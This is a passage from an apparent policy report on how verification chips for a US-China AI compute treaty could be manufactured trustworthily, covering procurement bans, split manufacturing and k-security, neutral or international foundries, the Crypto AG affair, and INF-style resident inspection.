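The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes US procurement rules, proposed detailed regulations in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. The council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) would require bidders to inquire into the origin of their chips and certify that none came from a banned company. A contractor that later found a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it. The rule would cover even the smallest purchases. The council estimated the cost to government and business at about 1.9 billion dollars over ten years.

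Agencies may keep equipment that they already own. The proposal also gives commercial products with no alternative source another year, until 23 December 2028.

The council justifies the ban on the grounds that chip production gives an adversary many opportunities to insert back doors. Coleman's panel had called wafer manufacture the least vulnerable stage. The two positions are compatible if the danger depends mainly on who controls the factory, and rival states cannot agree on who that should be.

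Chinese regulators have acted on similar suspicions. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that products from the US memory maker Micron had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, an AI accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely, and Nvidia denied that they contained back doors. A US-made verification chip would probably meet at least as much suspicion, because its purpose is to report on its host.

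These laws would still allow some uses of a rival's verification chip. Section 5949 governs federal purchases, so a private US data centre could install a module with an SMIC chip for its own work. It might then have trouble selling computing services to the government, because the proposed rule also covers commercial information technology services. Government data centres would need a waiver or a change in the law. The secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence can each waive the ban when critical national security interests require it, and an arms control agreement might qualify. Agency heads can grant more ordinary waivers when no compliant product is available at a reasonable price, but these last at most two years before they need renewal. Verification modules are meant to stay in place longer than that, so negotiators would do better to seek a permanent exemption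 in the law that implements the treaty.

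## Splitting production so that no factory makes the whole chip

The US military's trusted foundries lag behind the best foreign ones. *Revisiting Obfuscation Metrics for Trusted Fabrication of Designs* (Nigussie, 2023) therefore argues for split manufacturing, in which one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring and another adds the remaining wiring. This would let the military use foreign foundries without showing them a complete design. The idea is also attractive for a treaty, since each rival could make only part of the chip.

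### How two foundries make one chip

A chip's transistors lie at the bottom, under as many as a dozen layers of metal wiring. Small vertical connections called vias join each layer to the next. Foundries build a chip from the bottom up, so one foundry can stop partway and another can continue the work.

The design team draws the complete layout using a combined process design kit that contains both foundries' rules. It then divides the layout at one of the metal layers and sends only the lower part to the first foundry, which builds the transistors and lower wiring and ships the unfinished wafers. The second foundry aligns its equipment with the pattern on each wafer, by optical, electrical or mechanical means, and adds the upper layers. Polla (2011), in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, gave figures of 15 to 25 masks for the lower part and one to eight for the upper.

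The two processes must fit together at the cut. Perez and Pagliarini (2020), in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, explain that advanced foundries form each via together with the wire above it, so the first foundry's work must end with a finished layer of wires. The second foundry's vias must land on those wires with a margin for error on each side, so a 200 nm via with a 50 nm margin, for example, needs a wire at least 300 nm wide. Designers also have to redraw any ready-made block that the cut runs through, which can include memory blocks because they typically use four or five metal layers.

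A low cut hides more of the wiring from the first foundry. But the lowest wires are the finest, so the second foundry then needs almost the same equipment as the first. According to *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022), the upper part of a 45 nm chip typically requires a 110 nm factory if the cut comes after the third metal layer, while a 350 nm factory is enough if it comes after the sixth. Even these factories cost more than a billion dollars each, so the method mainly suits states that already have one.

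In the stacked variant, each foundry makes a separate die and an assembly plant joins them. The links between the dies can run through an interposer, a slice of silicon that holds only wires. No foundry then has to work on another's unfinished wafers. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) notes that a stack can have more than two parts, which would let a third country make one. However, each extra part can make the layout more expensive, according to *3D Integration* (2019).

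### The IARPA programme

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed split manufacturing to the US defence research agency DARPA in about 2006. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took up the idea and presented its Trusted Integrated Chips programme to prospective bidders in July 2011. The agency wanted to get the performance of the best foreign foundries, keep its designs secret and have "near 100% assurance" that the chips contained no malicious circuitry. The programme was to start at 130 nm and reach 22 nm in about four years.

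GlobalFoundries made the lower parts of the first chips and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, added the wiring, according to Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013). Six teams shared the wafers, and each added its own layer on top of its chips. Raytheon added an image sensor, for example, and Bell Labs added optical components. By October 2013 the programme was moving to 65 nm and planned to go on to 28 nm in 2014.

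The chips worked, and Perez and Pagliarini report almost no manufacturing faults and a performance loss of about 5 per cent. For comparison, the Carnegie Mellon team had 130 nm designs made both ways, once split between GlobalFoundries in Singapore and IBM in Burlington, and once entirely in Singapore. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* reports successful demonstrations down to 28 nm, but also continuing doubts in the industry about practicality, yield (the share of chips that work) and cost. In 2020 split manufacturing was still not part of the ordinary supply chain.

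The programme had split designs between two factories, but both came under one owner when GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip business. A treaty that relied on two independent factories would need a rule about who may buy them.

### What the lower layers give away

Splitting keeps a design secret only if the first foundry cannot work out the missing wires. Layout software tends to place connected gates close together to save space and time, so their positions are a clue to the wiring. In 2013 Rajendran and colleagues used this clue and a few others to recover 96 per cent of the missing connections in a set of test circuits. But the circuits were very small, with at most 3,513 gates.

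Larger circuits have proved much harder to reconstruct. By 2018 Wang and colleagues, using additional clues such as timing and the direction of cut wires, had recovered 93 per cent of the connections in the 3,513-gate circuit but only 17 per cent in one with about 94,000 gates. In a circuit of 847,000 gates, Magaña and colleagues got no more than 5.5 per cent right, although one of their methods produced a shortlist that included the correct partner 82 per cent of the time. In *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property*, Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019) write that nobody had yet recovered all the missing connections of a large design from its lower layers.

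A simple verification chip may be too small for split production to protect its design. Nigussie lists an encryption circuit of about 16,500 standard cells and the Ibex processor at about 15,600. A chip that only fingerprints and signs data might need little more than these two parts, so its size would fall between the circuits that researchers recovered almost completely and those they mostly could not recover.

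Designers can remove the clues, but doing so makes the chip larger and increases its power use. Rajendran and colleagues tried swapping some connections, but their own attack still recovered 87 per cent. Patnaik and colleagues instead moved selected wires above the cut. In the 3,513-gate circuit, this reduced the share of those wires that an attacker recovered from 98 per cent to zero, and added 17 per cent to the chip's area and 9 per cent to its power use. They also scrambled the netlist and restored the true connections only in the upper wiring. This too reduced recovery to zero, and increased power, delay and area by less than 10 per cent overall.

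### When both sides know the design

Those studies measure how well splitting keeps a design secret from a foundry. Both states would know the design of a treaty chip, because they have to read it before they can trust the chip. Perez and Pagliarini consider a foundry that already has the netlist and conclude that this "completely nullifies" the method's security. A foundry controlled by either state would have the netlist from the start.

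*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* proposes a cheaper method that has the same limitation. The designer adds gates that make the chip malfunction unless they receive the right fixed signals, and a trusted packaging plant wires in those signals later, so nobody has to split the wafer work. A packaging plant can cost as little as $50 million. But the security proof assumes that the foundry does not have the original netlist. A foundry that had it could compare it with the altered layout and probably work out the signals.

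A foundry that has the netlist may know which gate signals whether a training run exceeded the limit, but to tamper with that gate, it must still find it on the wafer among thousands of others, many of them identical. *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) uses this difficulty to defend a chip against a foundry that knows the whole circuit. The method moves enough wires to a separate, trusted layer that the foundry cannot tell which physical gate plays which role.

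They call their measure k-security. A physical gate is a candidate for a role in the netlist if the foundry can assign it that role and still match everything else it sees to the netlist. A design is k-secure if every role has at least *k* candidates. If *k* is only 1, some role has a single candidate, and the foundry can identify that gate for certain.

One example is a chain of six gates, A1, I1, A2, I2, A3 and I3, in which each gate feeds the next. The A gates are AND gates and the I gates are inverters. All the chain's connections to the rest of the chip run above the cut.

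- If the foundry can see all five wires in the chain, it can count along from one end and identify every gate, so *k* = 1.
- If the wire from I1 to A2 moves above the cut, the foundry sees a pair of gates and a string of four. The string could be either the first four gates of the chain or the last four, so each role has two candidates and *k* = 2.
- If the wire from I2 to A3 moves up as well, the foundry sees three identical pairs. Any of the three AND gates could be A2, so *k* = 3. Hiding the other three wires adds nothing, because the chain has only three gates of each type.

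A foundry that wants to alter A2 now has a one-in-three chance of picking the right gate. It could alter all three AND gates, but that would leave more for an inspector to find and be more likely to disrupt the chip's normal operation.

High values of *k* require much longer wiring. In one small test circuit, hiding every wire raised *k* to 48 but made the wiring almost six times as long. The measure may also overstate security, because it is based only on the visible connections, and a gate's position can reveal its role too. Knechtel and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues that used patterns in the layout to challenge the security that *k* is meant to guarantee.

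A foundry that needs only one bad chip, for instance to steal a model, could alter a different candidate in each of 48 chips and be sure that one of them was right. It would have to hope that testing did not reveal the 47 wrong guesses. Inspectors who opened one chip in a thousand would have a 4.7 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 48, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single altered chip. Even the higher chance is too low to reassure a Prover.

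The protection also disappears once the first foundry sees the complete layout, which its government needs to check the finished chips. The two states could preserve the protection for one batch by delaying that disclosure. They would agree on the netlist, and the state responsible for the upper wiring would draw the layout and publish a hash of it, so that it could not change the layout later. It would reveal the upper part only after the other state had delivered its wafers. The first foundry would then know the role of every gate, so the next batch would need a new layout and new masks.

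One of Polla's suggestions would make this cheaper. The first foundry could produce a regular array of gates with no particular purpose, and the second could wire them into a working circuit. Polla described such wafers as raw material that is easier to inspect for Trojans, but warned of a significant loss in design quality. A verification chip that only fingerprints and signs data could probably tolerate that loss. One state could then stockpile identical wafers, and the other could change the wiring for every batch by replacing only the upper masks.

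### If each rival makes one part

A Chinese foundry could make the transistors and a US foundry could add the upper wiring. Most research on split manufacturing assumes that the second foundry is honest, and Knechtel and colleagues list the ordinary method as giving no protection if it isn't. Some researchers have studied the reverse case, in which only the second foundry is suspect. Knechtel and colleagues doubt that this case matters in practice, because the lower part of the chip is the expensive part to make, and a customer who trusted a foundry to make it would hardly need to split the chip. Under a treaty, however, each side would distrust the other's foundry.

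*Making Split-fabrication More Secure* addresses the case where both foundries are dishonest. Its method depends on an unusual transistor with contacts on its top and bottom, which lets each foundry wire the chip from one side. The method would not work with the conventional transistors that existing factories make. The test designs were ten standard benchmark circuits.

With ordinary transistors, the Chinese foundry would have the better chance of making a change that nobody can see, because it controls the dopants and the choice of cells. Polla expected that malicious circuits added by the first foundry would either be detected or "simply not powered", since the second foundry lays the upper wiring. That may stop an extra block of circuitry, but an altered gate receives power along with its neighbours. Hiding wires makes the right gate harder to find, but it doesn't make the alteration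 easier to see.

The US foundry could hardly change transistors that already lie under finished wiring, but it could add or reroute wires. It would also know the role of every gate and be the last to handle the wafers. China could check the wiring fairly well by opening some chips, since extra wires are among the easier changes to see. The treaty would have to let China take finished chips at random, since its foundry would otherwise never handle one.

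A split chip can be trusted only if neither part has been tampered with. Dividing the work between rivals gives both an opportunity to tamper, while using a single foundry would give it to only one. In return, the Chinese foundry has to work without knowing the role of each gate, and the US foundry has to work with transistors it did not make. The United States benefits most from this exchange if the hidden wires conceal those roles.

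Sabotaging the yield would be easier than inserting a Trojan and much harder to prove. The Chinese foundry could deliver transistors that were slightly too weak, or the US foundry could place its vias slightly off target. Either way the chips would fail, and each side could blame the other. Knechtel and colleagues mention a partial remedy proposed by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which is to finish some wafers with wiring designed only for testing. The US foundry could use these wafers to document the condition of the transistors on arrival. China would have no equivalent check on the upper wiring until the chips were complete. It would also want every rejected wafer back, in case the US foundry had reported good ones as scrap.

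Supply would depend on both governments for as long as the treaty lasted. The two foundries would have to share their design rules and keep their processes compatible, despite export controls and the US restrictions on buying SMIC's chips. Either government could stop production by holding back its part, and would be most tempted to during a dispute over compliance.

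## Factories in neutral countries or owned by an international body

If neither rival trusts the other's factory, a third party could make the whole chip. The two states could order it from a commercial foundry in another country, which can already produce in volume, or from a state-backed research factory, such as IHP in Germany or imec in Belgium, which mainly develops technology and regularly hosts outsiders. An international organisation could also own or lease a factory and employ its staff, though nobody has yet tried this for chips.

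All three depend on the maker actually being neutral, not just having a reputation for it. Buyers of cipher machines once relied on a Swiss company's reputation for neutrality, and most of them were deceived for decades.

### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, made cipher machines for governments. Swedish intelligence would not let him sell to countries such as Indonesia and Egypt, so he moved his business to Switzerland, which had fewer export restrictions. According to the Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, his company, Crypto AG, opened there in 1952.

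By then Hagelin already had an understanding with US intelligence. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a syndicated Washington Post investigation based on internal CIA and West German histories, traces the understanding to a 1951 dinner in Washington. Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. In 1967 the company launched an electronic model whose inner workings the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. An NSA analyst had realised that a circuit could appear to produce endless random characters but repeat itself soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

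In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for about $5.75 million, each paying half. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the purchase behind shell companies and bearer shares, which can be held without registering the owner's name. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role.

More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines. The company made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. At times, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from its machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought any, because they were suspicious of the company's ties to the West.

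Some of the company's own engineers came close to discovering the truth. Two of them found that they could break one machine's code by comparing just 100 characters of an encrypted message with the original. One of them, Mengia Caflisch, later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read the traffic. The company had already built 50 machines with it when managers noticed. They sold those to banks and went back to the rigged algorithm for the rest. Another engineer lost his job in 1977 after fixing the weaknesses in Syria's machines.

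The owners wanted algorithms that would pass the usual statistical tests, with flaws that would look like human mistakes if anyone found them. The altered random-number generator that Becker and colleagues described also passed its statistical tests. Argentina grew suspicious and complained in 1982, but a company adviser blamed an outdated speech scrambler and Argentina kept buying. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, held him for nine months and then resumed its purchases almost immediately. The BND sold its share to the CIA for $17 million in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

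The Swiss state did not protect the customers either. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence (GPDel), found that the foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned the company. The service gathered details of the weak algorithms to read other countries' messages itself, later with American consent. Swiss federal police investigated the ownership in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without identifying the owners, although the intelligence service already knew who they were. Reuters reported that the cabinet blamed the intelligence leadership for the concealment. The committee also concluded that this kind of cooperation was legal, and that Swiss law still let the intelligence service and a foreign partner use a Swiss company to spy on other countries.

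The committee found no weak machines among those that Swiss agencies bought from Crypto AG. The agencies had experts who could examine the devices and even influence their design. These checks mattered because another Swiss manufacturer did sell insecure equipment to the federal government. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) cites a Swiss broadcaster that identified the company as Omnisec. The committee concluded that Switzerland should buy encryption only from Swiss-owned companies that develop and build it in Switzerland, because it has almost no influence over foreign suppliers. By the same reasoning, China or the United States should refuse a Swiss verification chip unless the treaty gives it the access that Swiss officials had.

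Iran and Argentina could have opened their machines at any time, but access alone was not enough to find the flaws. The engineers who found them also knew the design and how to attack it. With a treaty chip, both states would have the full design, which would put them in a better position to find flaws. Assigning chips to customers at random, as Aarne and Petrie propose, would also make it hard for the maker to reserve a rigged version for one customer.

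### What neutrality would have to cover

Crypto AG was based in neutral Switzerland but had a hidden owner, so a treaty would have to require the factory to disclose all its ultimate owners, whether individuals or governments. The treaty would also have to provide for a veto over any sale, since a factory can be sold, as IBM's was.

The people who work in a factory matter as much as its owner, and some of them are not its employees. Engineers from equipment makers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands routinely work inside foundries to maintain the machines, and a rival state that cannot buy a factory may still be able to recruit one of them.

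A host government could order a factory to cooperate with its intelligence service, or could share what it learns with an ally. Before accepting a host, each rival would want to know which services the country exchanges intelligence with and whether its law permits joint operations like the Swiss one. A treaty promise of neutrality would be more convincing if the host also made it a crime to run such operations against the factory.

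In 2025, the Dutch and Chinese governments each found a way, within weeks, to interrupt production at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese parent company. The Dutch government took emergency powers over the company because it feared that technology would move to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Guangdong, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

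### Tools, software and materials

A factory with a neutral owner, staff and host country still depends on foreign suppliers. The US foreign direct product rule extends export controls to some goods that never enter the United States. The rule can apply to a product made using specified US technology or software, or made in a plant whose essential equipment was made using them. Nearly all foundries outside China use some US equipment.

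Most simple chips can still go to China without a US licence. A verification chip might need one, because since October 2022 one version of the rule has covered items that the seller knows will go into a supercomputer in China. The definition of a supercomputer depends on computing power and is broad enough to include large AI clusters. A Malaysian foundry shipping verification chips to a Chinese AI data centre might therefore need a US licence, even for chips made on a twenty-year-old process.

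Washington can also restrict what the factory buys. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China, and it lifted the restriction in July. TSMC, the largest foundry company, used to have open-ended permission to bring American tools into its plant in Nanjing, but since the start of 2026 it has needed an annual US licence. A treaty factory could hardly rely on smuggling to get spare parts, even though enforcement is imperfect. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies.

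China has similar powers over materials. In February 2025 it began requiring export licences for several products made of tungsten, which foundries use to connect transistors to the wiring above them. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent by value of certain Chinese rare earths. A month later it suspended those controls for a year under a truce in which the United States also suspended a rule extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to military users in Japan. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, produce about half the silicon wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

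A treaty could deal with some of this by having both governments issue standing licences and letting the factory stockpile materials and spare parts before production starts. Either government could still revoke its licences in a dispute, and the factory could then keep working only as long as its stockpile lasted.

### Pax Silica and the shortage of neutral hosts

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a grouping meant to secure AI supply chains. The founding signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

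The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls for cooperation in enforcing members' policies to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". It imposes no specific duties, and Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. On 15 November 2026, ten governments went a little further by proposing five working groups, including one on technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Their declaration did not name China, but it covered economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers.

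Signing gives Beijing a reason to doubt a country's foundries, even though it does not make them American agents. Most of the places with suitable factories have signed. CSIS suggested that buyers might see suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel as less politically encumbered than American ones, but the EU and Israel have both signed.

| Factory | Finest process | Most obvious tie to one side |
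|---|---|---|
| SilTerra, Malaysia | 110 nm | A Beijing investment fund bought 40% in 2021 |
| UMC Fab 12i, Singapore | 22 nm | Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica |
| ams OSRAM, Austria | 180 nm | The EU has signed Pax Silica |
| GlobalFoundries, Dresden, Germany | 22 nm | The owner also makes US military chips |
| Intel Fab 34, Ireland | Intel 4, a leading-edge process | American owner |
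| Tower, Migdal HaEmek, Israel | 130 nm | Israel was a founding signatory of Pax Silica |
| Semi-Conductor Laboratory, India | 180 nm | India signed the November 2026 declaration |

Austria and Ireland stay out of military alliances, but Austria's plant uses an old process and Ireland's belongs to Intel. Switzerland has no foundry for digital chips at 28 nm or finer. It also relies on American and Chinese technology, so Ibrahim (2026) asks in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* whether neutrality is still possible.

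Singapore looks like the best commercial option for a chip of moderate power, since UMC's factory there has a 22 nm process, a Taiwanese owner and large output. China would object to the Taiwanese ownership and to Singapore's political alignment. SilTerra looks more balanced because its majority owner is Malaysian, but Washington would object to the Beijing fund's stake. SilTerra's process might be good enough for a chip that only fingerprints and signs data at modest speed, but not for the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne want.

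Research factories have less capacity than commercial foundries, though perhaps enough for a small chip. About 1,100 chips of 25 square millimetres fit on a 200 mm wafer, so 100 wafers would yield roughly 100,000 chips if nearly all worked. A laboratory that keeps changing its equipment will find it harder to repeat a process reliably. IHP and imec also depend on European public money and partnerships with industry, so they are no more independent of politics than a commercial foundry.

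### What international ownership could add

No single host country is neutral enough, so both rivals and many other states could own the factory through an international organisation. The nearest example in arms control is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s uranium fuel bank, at a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their commercial supply through no fault of their own.

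The IAEA owns the uranium in its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan is responsible for the uranium's safety and security under a 2015 host agreement. The agency's board approved the rules for supplying it, and the director general applies them to each request. Voluntary contributions of about $150 million paid for the bank, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the agency negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China.

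A treaty could apply much of this to finished chips. An international body could own the stock, guard it with the host's help and release chips at random under rules that neither rival could change alone. Agreed transit routes would make it harder for a neighbouring state to delay a delivery.

The bank is a weaker model for production, because the IAEA stores uranium that commercial suppliers made. An inspector can confirm that uranium is suitable fuel by measuring the enrichment of a sample, but no measurement that simple can show that a chip can be trusted. The bank also took nearly nine years to set up, from the board's approval in December 2010 to the arrival of the first uranium in October 2019.

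CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has more experience with chips. Its engineers design radiation-resistant chips for particle detectors because ordinary ones would fail there. CERN owns no foundry and orders its wafers from commercial companies, including TSMC, sometimes with imec as an intermediary. Physicists at many institutes test the chips. Each member state has one vote on the council that governs CERN.

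An international verification agency could work the way CERN does, owning the design, ordering the chips and testing them without building a factory. But CERN mainly has to worry about radiation and faulty batches, and has little reason to suspect a foundry of spying on its detectors. Neither the United States nor China is a CERN member state, and CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine. An agency for verification chips would need rules that kept both rivals in during that kind of crisis.

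Leasing an existing production line would give the agency more control than placing orders. The lease could bar local police from entering the premises without permission, as host agreements commonly do for international organisations, and let the agency admit on-site staff from both sides. The agency would still need American tools and Chinese materials, and its employees would still be citizens of particular countries.

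### One more possible conspirator

Using a third-party factory changes whom the rivals must suspect of tampering. The United States knows to watch China if China makes the chips, but if a Malaysian company makes them, each rival has to watch the other, and the company or its government might have plans of its own. Neither rival starts with legal power over a third-party factory, however, so both can ask for the same access without either having to open its own secure plant.

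Ilhan and colleagues want neutral authorities to check manufacturing, and such a body could examine chips from any factory. How much this helps depends on whether the authority could tamper with the chips itself. Suppose a factory and an authority each have an independent 5 per cent chance of secretly working for one rival. If the authority handles chips or keys in a way that lets it tamper with them, the rival needs to control only one of the two, and the chance that it controls at least one is 9.75 per cent. If the authority can only inspect, and an honest inspection always finds the change, the rival must control both, which has a 0.25 per cent chance.

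Both assumptions are optimistic. An honest authority would probably miss a single altered chip, because it can open only a sample. And the two bodies might not be independent if they shared a host, a funder or a friendly intelligence service. In the Crypto affair, Swiss intelligence kept the company's secret while Swiss police were investigating the company.

The authority should therefore be based in a different country from the factory, be funded by both rivals, and have no access to signing keys. It should also let each rival take chips to its own laboratory. A corrupt authority could still clear a bad batch or falsely condemn a good one, but other laboratories could contradict it. The authority might mainly benefit third countries, since most of them have no laboratory that could judge a dispute between the United States and China.

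## Production under the eyes of resident inspectors

A state might accept chips from a factory it distrusts if its own inspectors could watch the work. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To check that production had stopped, each country kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for almost 13 years.

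### Votkinsk and Magna

The first 24 American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, on 2 July 1988, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official US history available from the Federation of American Scientists. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah. Each side could station up to 30 people, who could patrol the perimeter and watch the exits but could not enter the plant.

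Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so the Americans had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister. In return, the United States opened to Soviet inspectors its Magna plant, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

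The treaty's inspection protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, required the host to declare every shipment through the main gate that was large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle that left, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold such a missile. They could also measure and image the canister of a declared missile, and eight times a year they could look inside a canister. The host's escorts countersigned the measurements.

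The Americans planned to image the canisters with CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to its storage of data on magnetic tape, its operating procedures and its radiation safety. On 1 March they sent out a missile but would not let the Americans scan it. The railcar stood under guard in the American compound until 9 March, when Soviet officials took it away and sent out two more missiles without scans.

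The inspectors still had the right to open a canister, and they used it on the first missile. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant. By the end of March CargoScan was in use under revised procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A chip treaty could lead to similar arguments about what a microscope or camera may record. Chips are easier than missiles to keep in a sealed store, so the treaty could forbid any batch to leave until the two sides settle the argument.

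Monitoring at the two plants cost the United States an average of about $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars (more than $30 million today). That was around ten times the cost of a year's short inspections at missile bases. The full cost was higher, because agencies left out the salaries of full-time military staff, according to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991).

The INF monitoring ended in May 2001, but American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US defence agency that ran the site, says that START monitoring did not use X-ray images. Monitors measured canisters, looked inside vehicles and recorded a unique identifier on each missile. Under the State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, the host had to give at least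 30 minutes' notice before a missile reached the gate.

The last 20 American monitors left on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. The United States had wanted them to stay, but Russia refused, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). The next treaty, New START, had no continuous monitoring at missile plants. It required only notice within 48 hours when a missile or other item limited by the treaty left a plant, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

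Resident inspection lasts only as long as the host government permits it. If inspectors had to leave, a chip treaty would lose less than START did. Once START's monitors left Votkinsk, they could no longer check new missiles made there, but chips already made under supervision would remain trustworthy as long as nobody could tamper with them or replace them.

### What nuclear inspectors do inside a plant

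Inspectors can monitor missile production from the factory gate because missiles are too big to hide. A verification chip fits in a pocket, and an altered one has the same size and weight as a good one. Chip inspectors would have to work inside the factory and understand what its machines were doing.

IAEA inspectors already work inside nuclear reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and extract its plutonium, to check that no plutonium goes missing. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock at a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990. They copied readings for 25 tanks from the plant's own paper chart recorders. The operator could have falsified the charts, but making so many agree by hand would have been hard. A chip factory keeps its records in databases,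 where software could produce consistent false entries with much less effort.

The IAEA faced a harder task at Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Inspectors had to verify the building as well as the plutonium, and much of the pipework would end up inside sealed radioactive cells. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, write that the inspectors could not check every relevant feature. The inspectors ranked the features by importance, checked some completely, sampled others, and rechecked some of the pipework at random just before the cells closed for good. A laser scanner recorded the pipe layout so that a later scan could reveal changes.

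Chip inspectors would have a similar problem, because each layer of a chip covers the one below it. Inspectors who receive only finished chips have to strip off the wiring to see the transistors. Resident inspectors could take a wafer from the line before the factory adds the wiring.

Measurement is easier for the nuclear inspectors, however. They can measure the plutonium in their samples and compare the total with the operator's accounts. Chip inspectors have to check the whole pattern of transistors on a chip, and these far outnumber the pipes at Rokkasho.

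Rokkasho also showed that inspectors need to be involved early. The IAEA had not worked out its requirements when it first saw the design, and the operator's contracts then made changes very difficult. Johnson and Ehinger recommend designing the inspectors' systems together with the plant. A treaty that used an existing chip factory would require adding cameras, seals and instruments to a building not designed for them.

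### Aarne and Petrie's plan for supervised production

Aarne and Petrie describe how resident inspection could work for verification chips. An international body, the main member states, or both would supervise production.

They would lock the factory's equipment to the approved design, where feasible, so that each machine would need the international body's authorisation to make anything else. This would be hard because a lithography machine, which prints patterns on wafers with light, will print from whatever mask someone loads, and a machine that implants dopants holds no design, only settings such as the dose and energy of its beam. In practice the lock would be a list of permitted masks and settings, enforced by software that the factory or the machine's maker might be able to change.

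Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would have at least one person on site at all times. Filling one post around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so the 30 inspectors allowed at Votkinsk could have filled about seven posts. A chip factory may have hundreds of machines, so inspectors would have to rely on cameras for most of the monitoring.

Aarne and Petrie would also restrict access to the site and check its staff for links to intelligence agencies. The host government is best placed to do these checks, but it may also be the party under suspicion.

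After manufacture, someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test sites, so the factory could not steer bad ones to a tester it had corrupted. Tamper-evident packaging would protect them on the way. The chips would then go through the sampled inspection and random assignment to customers described earlier. A trusted facility could destroy devices that failed.

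Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole procedure. They argue that secrecy would achieve little because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedure anyway. Independent researchers could obtain randomly selected devices to attack. Authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, would try to corrupt production and receive rewards if they succeeded.

Unlike the other measures, these exercises could provide evidence of how often the inspectors catch a real attempt at tampering. If a team slipped ten altered masks into the factory and the inspectors found only six, both states would know that the system needed improvement. But an agency with a very good method might prefer to save it for later rather than reveal it in an exercise.

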